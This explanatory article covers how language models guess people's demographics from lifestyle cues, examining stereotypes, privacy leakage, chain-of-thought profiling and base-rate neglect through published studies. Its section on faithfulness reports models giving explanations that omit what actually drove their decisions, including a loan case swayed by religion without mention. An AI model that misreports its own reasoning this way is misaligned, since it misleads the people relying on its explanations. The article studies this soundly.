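# How language models guess age, income and occupation from lifestyle cues, and the stereotypes in those guesses

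## What it means for a language model to guess who someone is

Demographic inference means guessing a person's age, income, occupation, class or similar attribute from other information about them. Marketers do this as part of their work, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do it whenever someone asks, and often without a request. Panda (2024), in *LLMs' ways of seeing User Personas*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of a rural Indian phone user who plays games, listens to music and prefers Chinese phones. GPT-4 guessed that the user was 15 to 30 years old, had a lower to middle income and was a student or young professional.

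Games, music and an inexpensive phone are lifestyle cues, which are habits, hobbies, purchases, devices or places visited that do not directly reveal a person's demographics. GPT-4 inferred the age and income from these cues. The result is plausible enough, but plenty of people past 30 also play games on inexpensive phones. How much to trust such a guess depends on several things that are easy to confuse with one another.

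### How a text predictor links habits to groups

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that its developers train on huge amounts of text. Given a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Training adjusts the numbers to make the one that actually came next more probable. Developers later train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A user or a program gives the finished model a piece of text, called a prompt, and the model answers by continuing it.

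A language model learns that retirees play bingo without being taught it explicitly. If a forum post mentions someone's weekly bingo night and then their grandchildren and pension, a model that has learned this link predicts the later words better, and training adjusts the model to predict better. Over billions of passages, the model learns to link car brands to salaries and packed lunches to jobs in the same way.

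The model learns this way how people write, which only loosely reflects how they live. Its training text includes novels, advertising copy and jokes about golfers, so a pairing that is rare in life can be common in the text. Some populations also write far more of the text than others. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) argues that models learn social and economic rules of thumb from predominantly Western text and then apply them to people in India or Nigeria.

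### Status and stereotype

"Class" is hard to define, so researchers mostly measure socioeconomic status instead. Lancaster University's psychology glossary defines this as relative standing based on some combination of education, occupational prestige and income. The three often don't match. A junior academic may have the education without the income, and a successful scaffolder the reverse. Experiments on language models often simplify the concept further. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used just two values, high and low.

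"Stereotype" is harder to define, because people disagree about whether a stereotype has to be false. In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) start from the Oxford English Dictionary's definition, a "widely held but fixed and oversimplified image", and describe three rival traditions in social science. Economists have tended to treat stereotyping as the rational use of group averages when little is known about the individual. A sociological tradition treats stereotypes as incorrect and derogatory generalisations that arise from prejudice. Psychologists who study social cognition treat stereotypes as mental shortcuts that start from real differences between groups and may exaggerate them. Bordalo and colleagues base their own model on this last view.

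Philosophers have argued over the same point. In *What is a Stereotype?* (2015), Erin Beeghly defends a "descriptive view", on which calling something a stereotype does not by itself establish that it is objectionable. In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, Beeghly also rejects the idea that stereotypes are wrong because they are false, and says that people who care about social justice should welcome that idea's rejection.

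A workable definition for language models draws on both sides. A stereotype is a generalised belief about a group, applied to an individual beyond what the evidence about that individual supports. The belief may be true of the group, so any fault lies in how it is applied to the individual.

Most familiar stereotypes assign a trait to a group, such as the idea that Florida residents are elderly or that the Irish have red hair. A model given a list of someone's hobbies has to infer the group from the traits instead. A hobby can be typical of pensioners even though most people who enjoy it are nowhere near retirement, so inferring the group correctly requires Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

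### Where the guessing happens

Sometimes the model profiles a third person, from a description or from data about their activity. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online comment about a nasty intersection where the writer always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that unusual manoeuvre. The data need not include anything the person wrote. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a model estimated age bracket, income bracket and party preference from the ads a person saw while browsing. Shuffling the ads within a session made little difference, which suggests that the model relied on their content. People profiled in these ways may never find out.

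A chatbot can also infer attributes of its user without being asked to. When the user asks for a recipe or career advice, the model adapts its answer to those attributes, which researchers call implicit personalization. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) introduces it with the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests that the user is American, so the answer should be brown. If the user writes the British "colour", the answer should be black and white.

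Language models can guess who someone is from hobbies and food as well as from spelling. In one conversation that Neplenbroek and colleagues constructed, a user introduces himself as a man and then talks about clothing design and other stereotypically female hobbies, and Google's Gemma 2 model comes to treat him as a woman. Such experiments have since become better controlled. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses matched five-turn dialogues on the same topic, one version with cues such as food, hobbies and behaviour and one without, and neither version names the demographic group. Any difference in the model's behaviour between the two versions must therefore come from the cues.

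Studies of personalization based on facts the user has supplied don't cover personalization based on a model's inferences. In *Tailored to you* (2026), the system prompts (standing instructions to the model) told the model to use the information it had about each participant and not to speculate beyond it. The paper lists the effects of inference-based personalization on users as an important gap.

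The remaining setting has no real person in it. A persona is a short description of a real or invented person that someone gives to a model or that a model writes. Product designers have long used personas as stand-ins for their customers, traditionally building them from interviews and observation. Panda suggests that a model could "continue to write" a thin persona to add detail, or answer questions as the character. Some researchers simulate whole panels of respondents, known as silicon samples. An invented gamer has no true age, so no single guess about him can be wrong, but a simulated population can still misrepresent the real one. If every gamer that a model invents is a 22-year-old student, a company that tests a product on them will get responses that don't represent its actual customers.

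### Four questions about one guess

Arguments over whether a model is "stereotyping" often stall because the two sides are answering different questions about the same guess:

- Is the association true of the group?
- Is the guess right for this person?
- Did the evidence warrant it?
- Does anything happen because of it?

We can answer yes to one of these questions and still know very little about the answers to the others. For example, people over 65 are more common in Florida than in the rest of the United States, so the association between Florida and old age is true. But Bordalo and colleagues point out that only about 17% of Florida's residents are elderly, and that the largest share is aged 19 to 44. Anyone who guesses that a given Floridian is over 65 will be wrong about five times in six.

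A guess can also be correct without being justified. A model that calls every mobile gamer a student will sometimes be right by luck. Researchers call it over-inference when a model states attributes that the available facts do not support, even if those attributes happen to be true. A justified guess can also be wrong. The hook-turn commuter may be a visitor on a six-month contract, but Melbourne would still have been the sensible guess for their home city.

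Whether a guess is justified also doesn't depend on how sensible the link sounds. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, found that clicking "Like" on Curly Fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence in their Facebook data. They could see no obvious connection between the two, but the data supported the inference, at least for that sample at that time. By contrast, GPT-4 attached a reasonable-sounding explanation to each line of its phone-user profile, and a fluent explanation can make readers think a guess is based on measurements when it isn't.

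Whether anything happens because of a guess needs a test of its own, and Jin and colleagues offer an exact one. Let *B* stand for the user's background and *Y* for the model's response. Implicit personalization exists if there are two backgrounds, *b*₀ and *b*₁, for which

P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*₀)) ≠ P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*₁)).

The notation do(…) means that the experimenter sets the background rather than merely observing it. The experimenter keeps the meaning of the question fixed, changes who seems to be asking, and checks whether the spread of possible answers changes. Jin and colleagues judged that they could not locate the inferred background inside a model and change it directly, so they rewrote each question in the style of another group and compared the answers in pairs. This workaround is reasonable, but a rewrite changes the wording as well as the apparent author, so some of the difference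 in the answers may come from the wording alone.

A positive result on that test can reflect good or bad behavior. Jin and colleagues consider the football answer good for the user, and worse educational help for people from poorer backgrounds plainly bad. A model that tells believers in misinformation what they want to hear pleases them but harms society.

Correct guesses can also do harm. Zaman and Garimella collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages flagged as stating demographics outright, and asked Meta's Llama 3.3 model to infer age bracket, gender and country from the rest. They traced much of its guessing to four stereotypes: that technical content comes from men, technical skill from Westerners, fluent English from Americans, and contemporary interests from young people. Users who fit these stereotypes lost privacy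 because the model correctly inferred their demographics from supposedly anonymous text. It misclassified users who didn't fit them, including half of the women, whom it took for men.

Kosinski and colleagues had made a similar point about older methods. They cite an American retailer that predicted pregnancies from shopping records and sent the women well-timed offers. Receiving vouchers for maternity clothes could endanger an unmarried woman in some families, whether or not she was pregnant.

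### Trait prediction before language models

Inferring who people are from what they leave behind is much older than chatbots. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, trace it to marketing, where firms want to reach particular buyers, and to computer forensics, where investigators want to know who is behind a message. By the 2010s researchers had settled on a standard method. *Computational Socioeconomics* (Gao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) describes it with an example from development economics. A poor country cannot afford to ask every household its income, but phone records cover nearly everyone. So researchers survey a few households, train a program to predict their incomes from their phone data, and use it to estimate everyone else's.

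The surveyed incomes are the labels, the known answers from which the program learns. A program of this kind that sorts people into groups is a classifier. Kosinski and colleagues had labels for 58,466 American volunteers, who shared their Facebook Likes along with profile details and, in many cases, test scores. The researchers built a giant table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 wherever a person had liked a page. They then compressed the columns into 100 summary components, *C*₁ to *C*₁₀₀, each of which captures a pattern of Likes that tend to go together. Age became a weighted sum:

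age = α + β₁*C*₁ + … + β₁₀₀*C*₁₀₀.

The researchers set the formula's weights using people whose age they knew, then tested it on people they had held back. Kosinski and colleagues distinguished recorded data from information that can be statistically predicted from it. People who hide their age on a profile control only what is recorded, so others may still be able to predict their age from the rest of their data.

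In *You Are What Apps You Use*, Malmi and Weber (2016) trained a classifier to predict six attributes of 3,760 American Android users from the apps they had opened in a month. The classifier gave each app its own weight. Fitbit and LinkedIn predicted a higher household income, an app called Job Search a lower one, and Snapchat an age of 18 to 32. Income was the hardest of the six attributes to predict. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used the Likes and status updates of 2,623 Americans to predict income, and found that these improved on a prediction from socio-demographic facts alone.

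Few studies tried to predict income, however. Of the 327 that Hinds and Joinson reviewed, 241 predicted gender and 157 predicted age, but only 22 predicted occupation, 13 income and one social class. This is partly because researchers chose traits for which labelled data existed, and an annual competition called PAN provided texts labelled with the writer's gender and age.

General language models removed the need for labelled training data. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the raw comments of Reddit users and asked it to guess eight attributes at once, including income, education and occupation, without training it on the task. They estimated that using the model cost about a hundredth as much as using human labellers.

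To compare GPT-4 with the older method, researchers trained classifiers on roughly 100,000 American census records and asked GPT-4 to make the same predictions without any examples. GPT-4 almost matched the classifiers on income, gender and place of birth. Although GPT-4 is now several generations old, the experiment still shows that much of what a census records about who earns what can be recovered from a model trained mainly to predict text.

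The older method was easier to inspect. Malmi and Weber could print the weight of each app, and they knew whose behaviour the weights described because their data came from a panel recruited to represent the American population. Someone who prompts a general model has no such weights to read and doesn't know whose behaviour the model learned from. To find out what Llama was relying on, Zaman and Garimella had to audit 600 of its written rationales, and Neplenbroek and colleagues note that models tend to give unfaithful accounts of their own reasoning.

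## From phone habits to age, income and occupation, step by step

Readers can check the rules in the reasons GPT-4 gave for its guesses about rural Indian phone users, though those reasons may not be what produced the guesses. Panda took three personas from *Understanding mobile usage in rural India-'09*, a study that Kaduskar, Nair and Ashok presented in 2010: Entertainment Seeker (the phone gamer described earlier), Dependent Family Talker, and Networker and Information Seeker. He gave GPT-4 each description and asked for an age range, income status, technology competence, occupation and social status.

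| Persona | Cue | Rule in GPT-4's explanation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment Seeker | Games, music, time with friends | Younger people do these things more | Aged 15 to 30 |
| Entertainment Seeker | Prefers Chinese phones | Chinese phones often cost less | Lower to middle income |
| Dependent Family Talker | Finds the phone intimidating and needs help | People who did not grow up with phones struggle with them | Aged 50 or over |
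| Dependent Family Talker | Rural home, no use of the phone for work | Rural people with no work use for a phone do farm or manual work | Farm or manual work, or else retired or a homemaker |
| Networker and Information Seeker | Uses the phone for contacts and business | People of working age do this most | Aged 25 to 45, small business owner |
| Networker and Information Seeker | Watches spending closely | People watch their money when they have little | Low to middle income |

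Panda concludes that GPT-4 replicated the personas' demographics "almost correctly", but the paper includes no comparison with the original data. It also omits the persona descriptions, so readers can't tell how much GPT-4 inferred and how much it repeated. For instance, GPT-4 calls the Networker "he", which suggests that the description gave his gender. Three personas are also too few to estimate accuracy, even if every guess was right.

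The rules themselves are easier to test, because other researchers and journalists were describing Indian phone users at around the same time.

### The rules against rural India in 2009

The rule that games and music suggest a young user is probably the best of these. Rural India had a young population, so a range of 15 to 30 would cover many phone users whatever they did with their phones. But music is weaker evidence of youth than games, because people of any age might want to use a phone as a radio. The Benton Institute's *Cellphone Entertainment Takes Off in Rural India* describes villages with no FM radio, where people called a number to hear recordings of Bollywood songs. Phone company executives estimated that close to 20 million Indians had used the service in a year.

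The rule about Chinese phones has some support too. Nokia had 62% of the Indian market, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and newer brands were winning rural customers with low prices. One of them, Micromax, made 70% of its sales in rural areas. A phone from outside the big brands therefore suggested a buyer who cared about price.

But the big brands sold cheap phones too. In *Rural India Calling*, Shilpa Sharma (2009) reported on fieldwork across Indian villages, where the most popular phone was the Nokia 1100. People liked it partly because it was good value. It had a monochrome screen and suited people who wanted little beyond calls and texts. Someone with the same budget who wanted games and music had a good reason to buy another phone, so the Entertainment Seeker's choice may reflect his tastes more than his income.

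GPT-4's inference from unease with phones to old age looks worse. It depends on younger people having grown up with the technology, and in rural India in 2009 few people of any age had. Sharma writes that most of rural India had skipped landlines and the internet and gone straight to mobile phones. Shopkeepers showed new users how to turn the handset on, and they most often asked how to save a contact. In one study most users didn't know about the # key, and some were confident that their phone didn't have one. A 25-year-old with a first phone could easily have found it intimidating.

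Gender is another possible explanation. Sharma found that phone ownership was largely limited to the earning man or the head of the household, mainly because women could not produce the proof of identity needed for a connection. A woman of 30 who occasionally used her husband's phone would fit the Dependent Family Talker about as well as a man of 60. The persona also hopes for a better education for their children, which sounds at least as much like a parent in their thirties as an older one. GPT-4 treated that hope as evidence of class and left the age at 50 or over.

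Farm work was a reasonable guess for anyone in a village, but the fact that the persona didn't use a phone for work doesn't make it more likely. Sharma describes farmers who called wholesalers to find the best price for their produce. WARC's *Understanding The "Three Indias"* describes Ramchandra, a farm worker paid by the day, who got all his jobs by phone and lost them if he couldn't be reached. If farm workers used phones for work as much as their neighbours did, this detail has no bearing on whether the persona farms, and if they used them more, it makes farm work less likely.

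The remaining rule, that people who watch their spending have little money, can't separate the poorer from the richer. Poor households have to watch their spending, but nearly everyone else does too. When Manglik, Ranjan and colleagues (2010) asked rural consumers what would make them mobile customers, a cheap way to communicate came first, ahead of reliability and privacy. Sharma describes rural Indians in general as constantly calculating what they would get for their money. A small business owner also has a reason to track phone costs that is unrelated to poverty.

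GPT-4's answers give a further reason to doubt this rule. It guessed a lower to middle income for the Entertainment Seeker, citing among its reasons that he does not monitor his phone expenses closely. The Networker does monitor his spending, and GPT-4 gave that as its reason for a low to middle income. Opposite habits led to nearly the same bracket, and GPT-4 put the Dependent Family Talker there too. The prompt mentioned rural India, and that setting alone could have produced all three answers.

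### How one guess becomes evidence for the next

GPT-4 used some of its guesses as evidence for others. It guessed that the Entertainment Seeker was a student or young professional "given their age and usage patterns", although the age was itself a guess. It placed the Dependent Family Talker in the lower or middle class based on an income and an occupation that it had just inferred. In this way, the model can guess income from a phone, occupation from that income, and class from that occupation.

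The chance that a whole chain is right is the product of the chances at each step:

P(income, occupation, class | phone) = P(income | phone) × P(occupation | income, phone) × P(class | occupation, income, phone).

If each step holds with probability 0.7 given the ones before it, all three hold with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34. Each step would need a probability of about 0.79 for the full chain to be more likely right than wrong. With five attributes, the number Panda asked for, the whole profile would be correct about 17% of the time if each step had a probability of 0.7.

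A guess about one attribute can be right more often than the whole chain of guesses that led to it, because a wrong step sometimes leads to a right answer. If the class guess is still right 40% of the time when the income or occupation is wrong, it is right about 55% of the time overall (0.34 + 0.51 × 0.4). So several attributes in a profile can be correct even when the profile as a whole doesn't fit the person.

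This is hard to see in the finished profile because a low income, farm work and a lower-class background fit together. But they fit because GPT-4 derived some of them from the others, so their agreement doesn't support the profile the way agreement among three independent reports would.

Summaries of a profile also tend to leave out the uncertainty. GPT-4's answers were full of "likely", "possibly" and "may", but Panda's summary of the Networker states that the age group "is 25-45 years".

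### Writing out the steps for location data

Xie, Jiao and colleagues (2025) tried to make this kind of chain explicit in *HiCoTraj*. Their method guesses someone's age, income and education from the places they visit, using chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A program first turns a week of visits into text that lists each venue's name, the arrival and departure times, and the type of activity. It also adds summaries, such as the average number of activities on weekdays and at weekends.

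The model then works through three stages:

1. It lists facts, such as the kinds of venue, the hours of activity and the order of visits, without interpreting them.
2. It describes the person's habits, including their spending, social life, surroundings and routine.
3. It infers the demographics. For income, it scores five indicators from 1 to 10: the price level of the venues, the neighbourhoods, the cost of leisure, the shops and the means of transport. It then picks one of six income brackets, states its confidence and ranks the alternatives.

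Xie and colleagues tested this with two small open models on 6,000 simulated people from a dataset called NUMOSIM. Their abstract calls the data "real-world", but the title of the NUMOSIM paper, which they cite, calls it a synthetic dataset. The people's incomes are simulated too, so the scores show how well the models' rules match those built into the data, which may differ from how real people live.

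| Attribute | Number of groups | Even random guessing | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 25% | 44.2% | 36.6% |
| Income | 6 | 16.7% | 29.3% | 28.5% |
| Education | 5 | 20% | 25.4% | 23.8% |

Both models beat random guessing but got most people wrong on every attribute, and they did especially badly on the less common groups. The F1 score reflects this because it weights each income bracket equally and is higher when a model finds a bracket's members without mislabelling others. Mistral scored 0.133 out of 1 on income. A model that was right just as often by putting everyone in one bracket would have scored about 0.08.

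Xie and colleagues call their method competitive with a conventional model trained on labelled examples. That seems generous, since the trained model reached about 68% accuracy on its best attribute and the language models reached at most 44%, though the language models needed no labelled examples.

Removing a stage barely changed Mistral's accuracy on income, which was 29.3% with all three stages, 29.0% without the analysis of habits, and 28.9% without the list of facts. With 6,000 people, differences this small could be due to chance, though Xie and colleagues take them as a sign that both stages contribute. The stages make the answer easier to follow, but there is little evidence that they improve accuracy.

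### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons, so they test faithfulness indirectly. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several methods. In one, researchers plant a misleading hint in the question and check whether the explanation mentions it. In others, they cut the written reasoning short or insert mistakes into it, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning.

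In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested models on questions designed to bring out social stereotypes. According to the summary in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models often justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the feature that had influenced them.

The same thing seems to happen when models guess occupations. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) had models guess people's occupations from images. The models named "homemaker" and "social worker" more often for women, and "criminal" and "business owner" more often for men. Yet most of their explanations cited cues such as a "thoughtful expression" or a smile. *DAIQ* (2025) found that some models assigned a demographic attribute even after describing their own reasoning about it as speculative or biased.

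Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such hidden influences systematically. They asked seven models to decide on job, loan and university applications, using two versions of each application that differed in one factor. They counted the factor as a hidden bias if it shifted the decisions and the models mentioned it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

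In one example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that were identical except that one included a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the application it rejected and the same ratio as acceptable in the one it approved, and it mentioned religion in neither decision. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Other hidden influences included English proficiency and formal writing, which could both easily serve as cues to class.

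However, models often cite what influences them. When a factor in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues did not count as a hidden bias, 83% of the time this was because the model had cited it openly.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the strongest case for taking explanations seriously. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. So they showed a second model an answer from the first, and asked it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question, with and without the explanation. They measured the benefit as

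gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, so the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some access to their own reasons and aren't just producing plausible stories.

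These findings are compatible with the hidden biases. A factor that changes four decisions in a hundred barely affects how predictable a model is on average, but it matters a great deal to the people whose loan decisions it changes. Mayne and colleagues also found that between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five observer models to the wrong prediction.

In one of their tasks, which resembles GPT-4's guesses about the phone users, models predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Their explanations were more likely to mislead when the second question changed the person's education or occupation. The paper gives two figures for the increase with education, 40% and 60%. Changing age, sex or race made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues think the models had difficulty describing how they used the most relevant facts,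 and were not hiding a bias. If so, explanations are least reliable at the step from occupation to income, which is central to profiles like GPT-4's.

We therefore can't tell from GPT-4's explanation whether the Chinese phone affected the Entertainment Seeker's estimated income. A better test would be to replace the phone with a Nokia, keep the rest of the description the same, and see whether the estimate changes.

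## Resemblance and base rates in the model's guesses

Another test of GPT-4's guess would keep the same phone habit in the prompt but state that most of the users are over 50. The estimated age should then rise, because a person with that habit is less likely to be young when fewer of the users are young.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A 75% chance is the same as odds of 3.

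posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, which is the group's share of the population. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the cue is inside the group than outside it. The posterior odds are the odds a careful guesser should give that the person belongs to the group after seeing the cue.

As an invented example, suppose 60% of people under 30 have a certain habit and 20% of everyone else does. The likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3.

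| Share of the population under 30 | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Chance that someone with the habit is under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35/65 ≈ 0.54 | 1.62 | 62% |
| 15% | 15/85 ≈ 0.18 | 0.53 | 35% |

"Under 30" is the better guess in the first population, but it is wrong about two times in three in the second. Someone who judges by how much the person resembles a typical young person will give the same answer both times, because the habit and the typical young person are the same in both populations. Psychologists call this judging by representativeness.

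Judging by resemblance can also ignore one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio, which is how common the cue is among people outside the guessed group. A music lover resembles a young person, but if older people listen to music just as much, the ratio is close to 1 and the cue is little evidence of age.

### Jack and Tom W.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the standard tests of whether people neglect base rates when they judge by resemblance in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). In one test, some participants read that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each person. Others read that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then saw the same description, supposedly drawn at random, of a 45-year-old man named Jack. He was married with four children, careful and ambitious, uninterested in politics,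 and fond of carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Kahneman and Tversky reported that both groups gave about the same probability that Jack was an engineer.

People did somewhat better in a recent replication in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people. Their average answer was 52% with 30 engineers and 68% with 70. That change is still too small. An answer of 52% at a base rate of 30% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which would give 86% with 70 engineers.

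The other problem describes Tom W., a graduate student who is clever, orderly and rather cold. One group of participants estimated how many graduate students were in each of nine fields, another rated how much Tom resembled the typical student in each, and a third ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them. The third group's ranking closely matched the second group's ratings, so small fields such as computer science came above much larger ones.

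*Fact Sheet Research on Bayesian Decision Theory* (2014) objects to the conclusion that these people neglected base rates. Kahneman and Tversky had pointed out that the personality tests behind Tom's description were unreliable, and the paper argues that this shows people should have disregarded the description, not that they neglected base rates. The two claims are closer than the objection implies, because someone who disregards the description has only the base rates left to go on. But the Tom W. problem does have a gap, because nobody knows the likelihood ratio for his description. Without it, the right ranking can't be calculated, and a participant who found the description very telling could defend putting computer science first.

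### The same problems for language models

Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave language models sixteen puzzles, most of which supplied every number needed, and then adapted versions of both problems. In one puzzle, 15% of a city's people are at least 185 cm tall, and a witness who is right 80% of the time describes an attacker as that tall. Combining the 15% base rate with the likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 gives a probability of about 41% that the attacker is that tall. The strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, got this right 96% of the time on average, while small or outdated models did so 11% of the time.

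The strongest models' worst score was 39%, on a version with a second witness who contradicts the first. Li and Rui counted 41% as the correct answer for this version too, but that looks wrong, because Bayes' rule gives 23% if the two witnesses err independently. Some of the answers they marked wrong may have been right.

So these models could apply Bayes' rule when a question looked like a probability exercise. The next test gave them a base rate but no likelihood ratio. The prompt described 100 successful professors, either 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities or the reverse, and asked for the probability that one of them, Jason, was a computer scientist. One description was neutral and presented him as 30, married, able and well liked. Another fitted a computer scientist and listed coding and mathematical puzzles among his hobbies. A third fitted a humanities professor and gave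 him an interest in travel and reading and a creative, emotional temperament.

Unlike the Tom W. problem, this design lets researchers test whether a judge uses base rates without knowing how diagnostic the description is. If the description's likelihood ratio is *L*, the posterior odds that the person is a computer scientist should be 3*L* when the group has 75 computer scientists and *L*/3 when it has 25. The first odds divided by the second equal 9, whatever *L* is. A judge who uses only resemblance gives the same odds both times, so the ratio is 1.

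| | Neutral description | Computer science description | Humanities description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ratio | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.86 | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.36 | 2.58 | 1.28 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9 | 1.52 | 1.60 |

Four of the six models used the base rate correctly when the description was neutral, and all six nearly ignored it when the description fitted a stereotype. In earlier studies with a 70 to 30 mix, people's ratio on the stereotyped descriptions was about 2, compared with a correct ratio of 5.4.

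GPT-4o put the chance that the person in the stereotyped description was a computer scientist at 78% when the base rate was 75%, which implies that the description barely matters (*L* ≈ 1.2). When the base rate was 25%, it answered 74%, which implies that the same description is strong evidence (*L* ≈ 8.5). These answers are inconsistent, because the details about coding and puzzles should carry the same weight in both groups. If 74% was right for the second group, the answer for the first should have been 96%.

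In the last test, the models had to supply the base rates themselves. Li and Rui described Adam, a graduate student in the US in 2021 who loves plants and animals, enjoys puzzles and is good with abstract ideas. They asked how likely he was to be studying agricultural and veterinary science, business administration or computer science. In separate prompts, they asked how many graduate students were in each field and how much Adam resembled the typical student in that field.

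All five models in this test gave agricultural and veterinary science the highest probability for Adam, although they estimated that only 2% to 5% of students study it. Across the answers, a field's probability correlated positively with Adam's resemblance to its students (0.87 to 0.98) and negatively with the field's size (−0.84 to −0.95).

The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because there were only three fields and Li and Rui wrote the description to fit the smallest. Any model that took the description seriously would tend to produce them. The size of the jump is better evidence. When GPT-4o considered all three fields together, it estimated that 4% of graduate students were in agricultural and veterinary science and gave Adam a 62% chance of being one of them. To justify that, his description would have to be about 39 times as common among those students as among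 all the others, yet plenty of business students love animals too.

Li and Rui also asked the models for both halves of the likelihood ratio. The resulting ratios were close to 1, which would leave Adam's chance at about 4%. That figure is probably too low, since a love of plants surely favours agriculture a little. The prompt was also confusing, because it asked for the probability that the sketch "was about Adam" if he was enrolled in a given field.

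### Prompts that demand or supply the base rate

Changing one word in the prompt corrected most of GPT-4o's error on the Jason problem. When asked to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it, GPT-4o worked through Bayes' rule step by step and gave about 95% and 66%, which raised the ratio for the computer science description from 1.25 to about 10. Asking for the "posterior" instead of the "probability" had a similar effect.

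Similar changes helped little in Adam's case. Li and Rui tried four rewordings, each more insistent than the last. With the first three, GPT-4o mentioned Bayes' rule but still went by resemblance. In the fourth, they told it to estimate the base rate and both likelihoods first and then combine them. That lowered the probability for agricultural and veterinary science to between 26% and 42%, still far above the field's share of students. The probability stayed high partly because GPT-4o didn't recall the base rate consistently. When asked directly, it put the field's share at 2% to 4%, but during the calculation it used figures between 10% and 30%.

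This suggests putting the real figure in the prompt as well as asking for the calculation. A shop that has its customers' ages can include them, so the model doesn't rely on a recalled or invented figure.

Stating the figures as counts may also help. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which this reduced base-rate neglect in both people and language models. In a group of 1,000 people from the older of the two invented populations, 90 of the 150 people under 30 have the habit, as do 170 of the other 850. So 90 of the 260 people with the habit, or 35%, are under 30.

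Li and Rui suspect that models that can do the calculation fail to do it unprompted because of the stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the preferred kind. Each comparison involves one good answer and one bad one, however common each kind is, so it rewards spotting distinctive features and carries no information about base rates. Worked maths problems, also common in training, would explain why the models do well once a question looks like an exercise. Li and Rui did not test this conjecture. Running the Jason test on a model before and after the comparison stage would be a good start.

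### Newer models

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and later tests only partly update the results. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) includes a base-rate question adapted from Kahneman and Tversky, but its twelve models date from 2022 to 2024. GPT-4 gave the rational answer in all 100 attempts and Claude 3 Opus in none. GPT-4's perfect score is hard to reconcile with its results on Jason. Familiarity may explain the difference, since Bini and colleagues adapted a famous problem, while Li and Rui wrote new descriptions.

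Bini and colleagues also told the models to think of themselves as rational investors, which raised the share of rational answers to questions about beliefs by only about 3 percentage points.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each question stated a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% and gave the accuracy of some test. To measure how far the answers followed the base rate, Jhang took logarithms of Bayes' rule:

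log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

Under Bayes' rule, if the likelihood ratio stays fixed, a plot of the log posterior odds against the log prior odds is a straight line with a slope of 1. Judging by resemblance alone gives a slope of 0. The people in *Twin-2K-500* had a slope of about 0.4, and GPT-4o had a slope of about 0.1 on the stereotyped computer scientist. The models in Jhang's study all had slopes near 1 and small errors, including Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a home computer.

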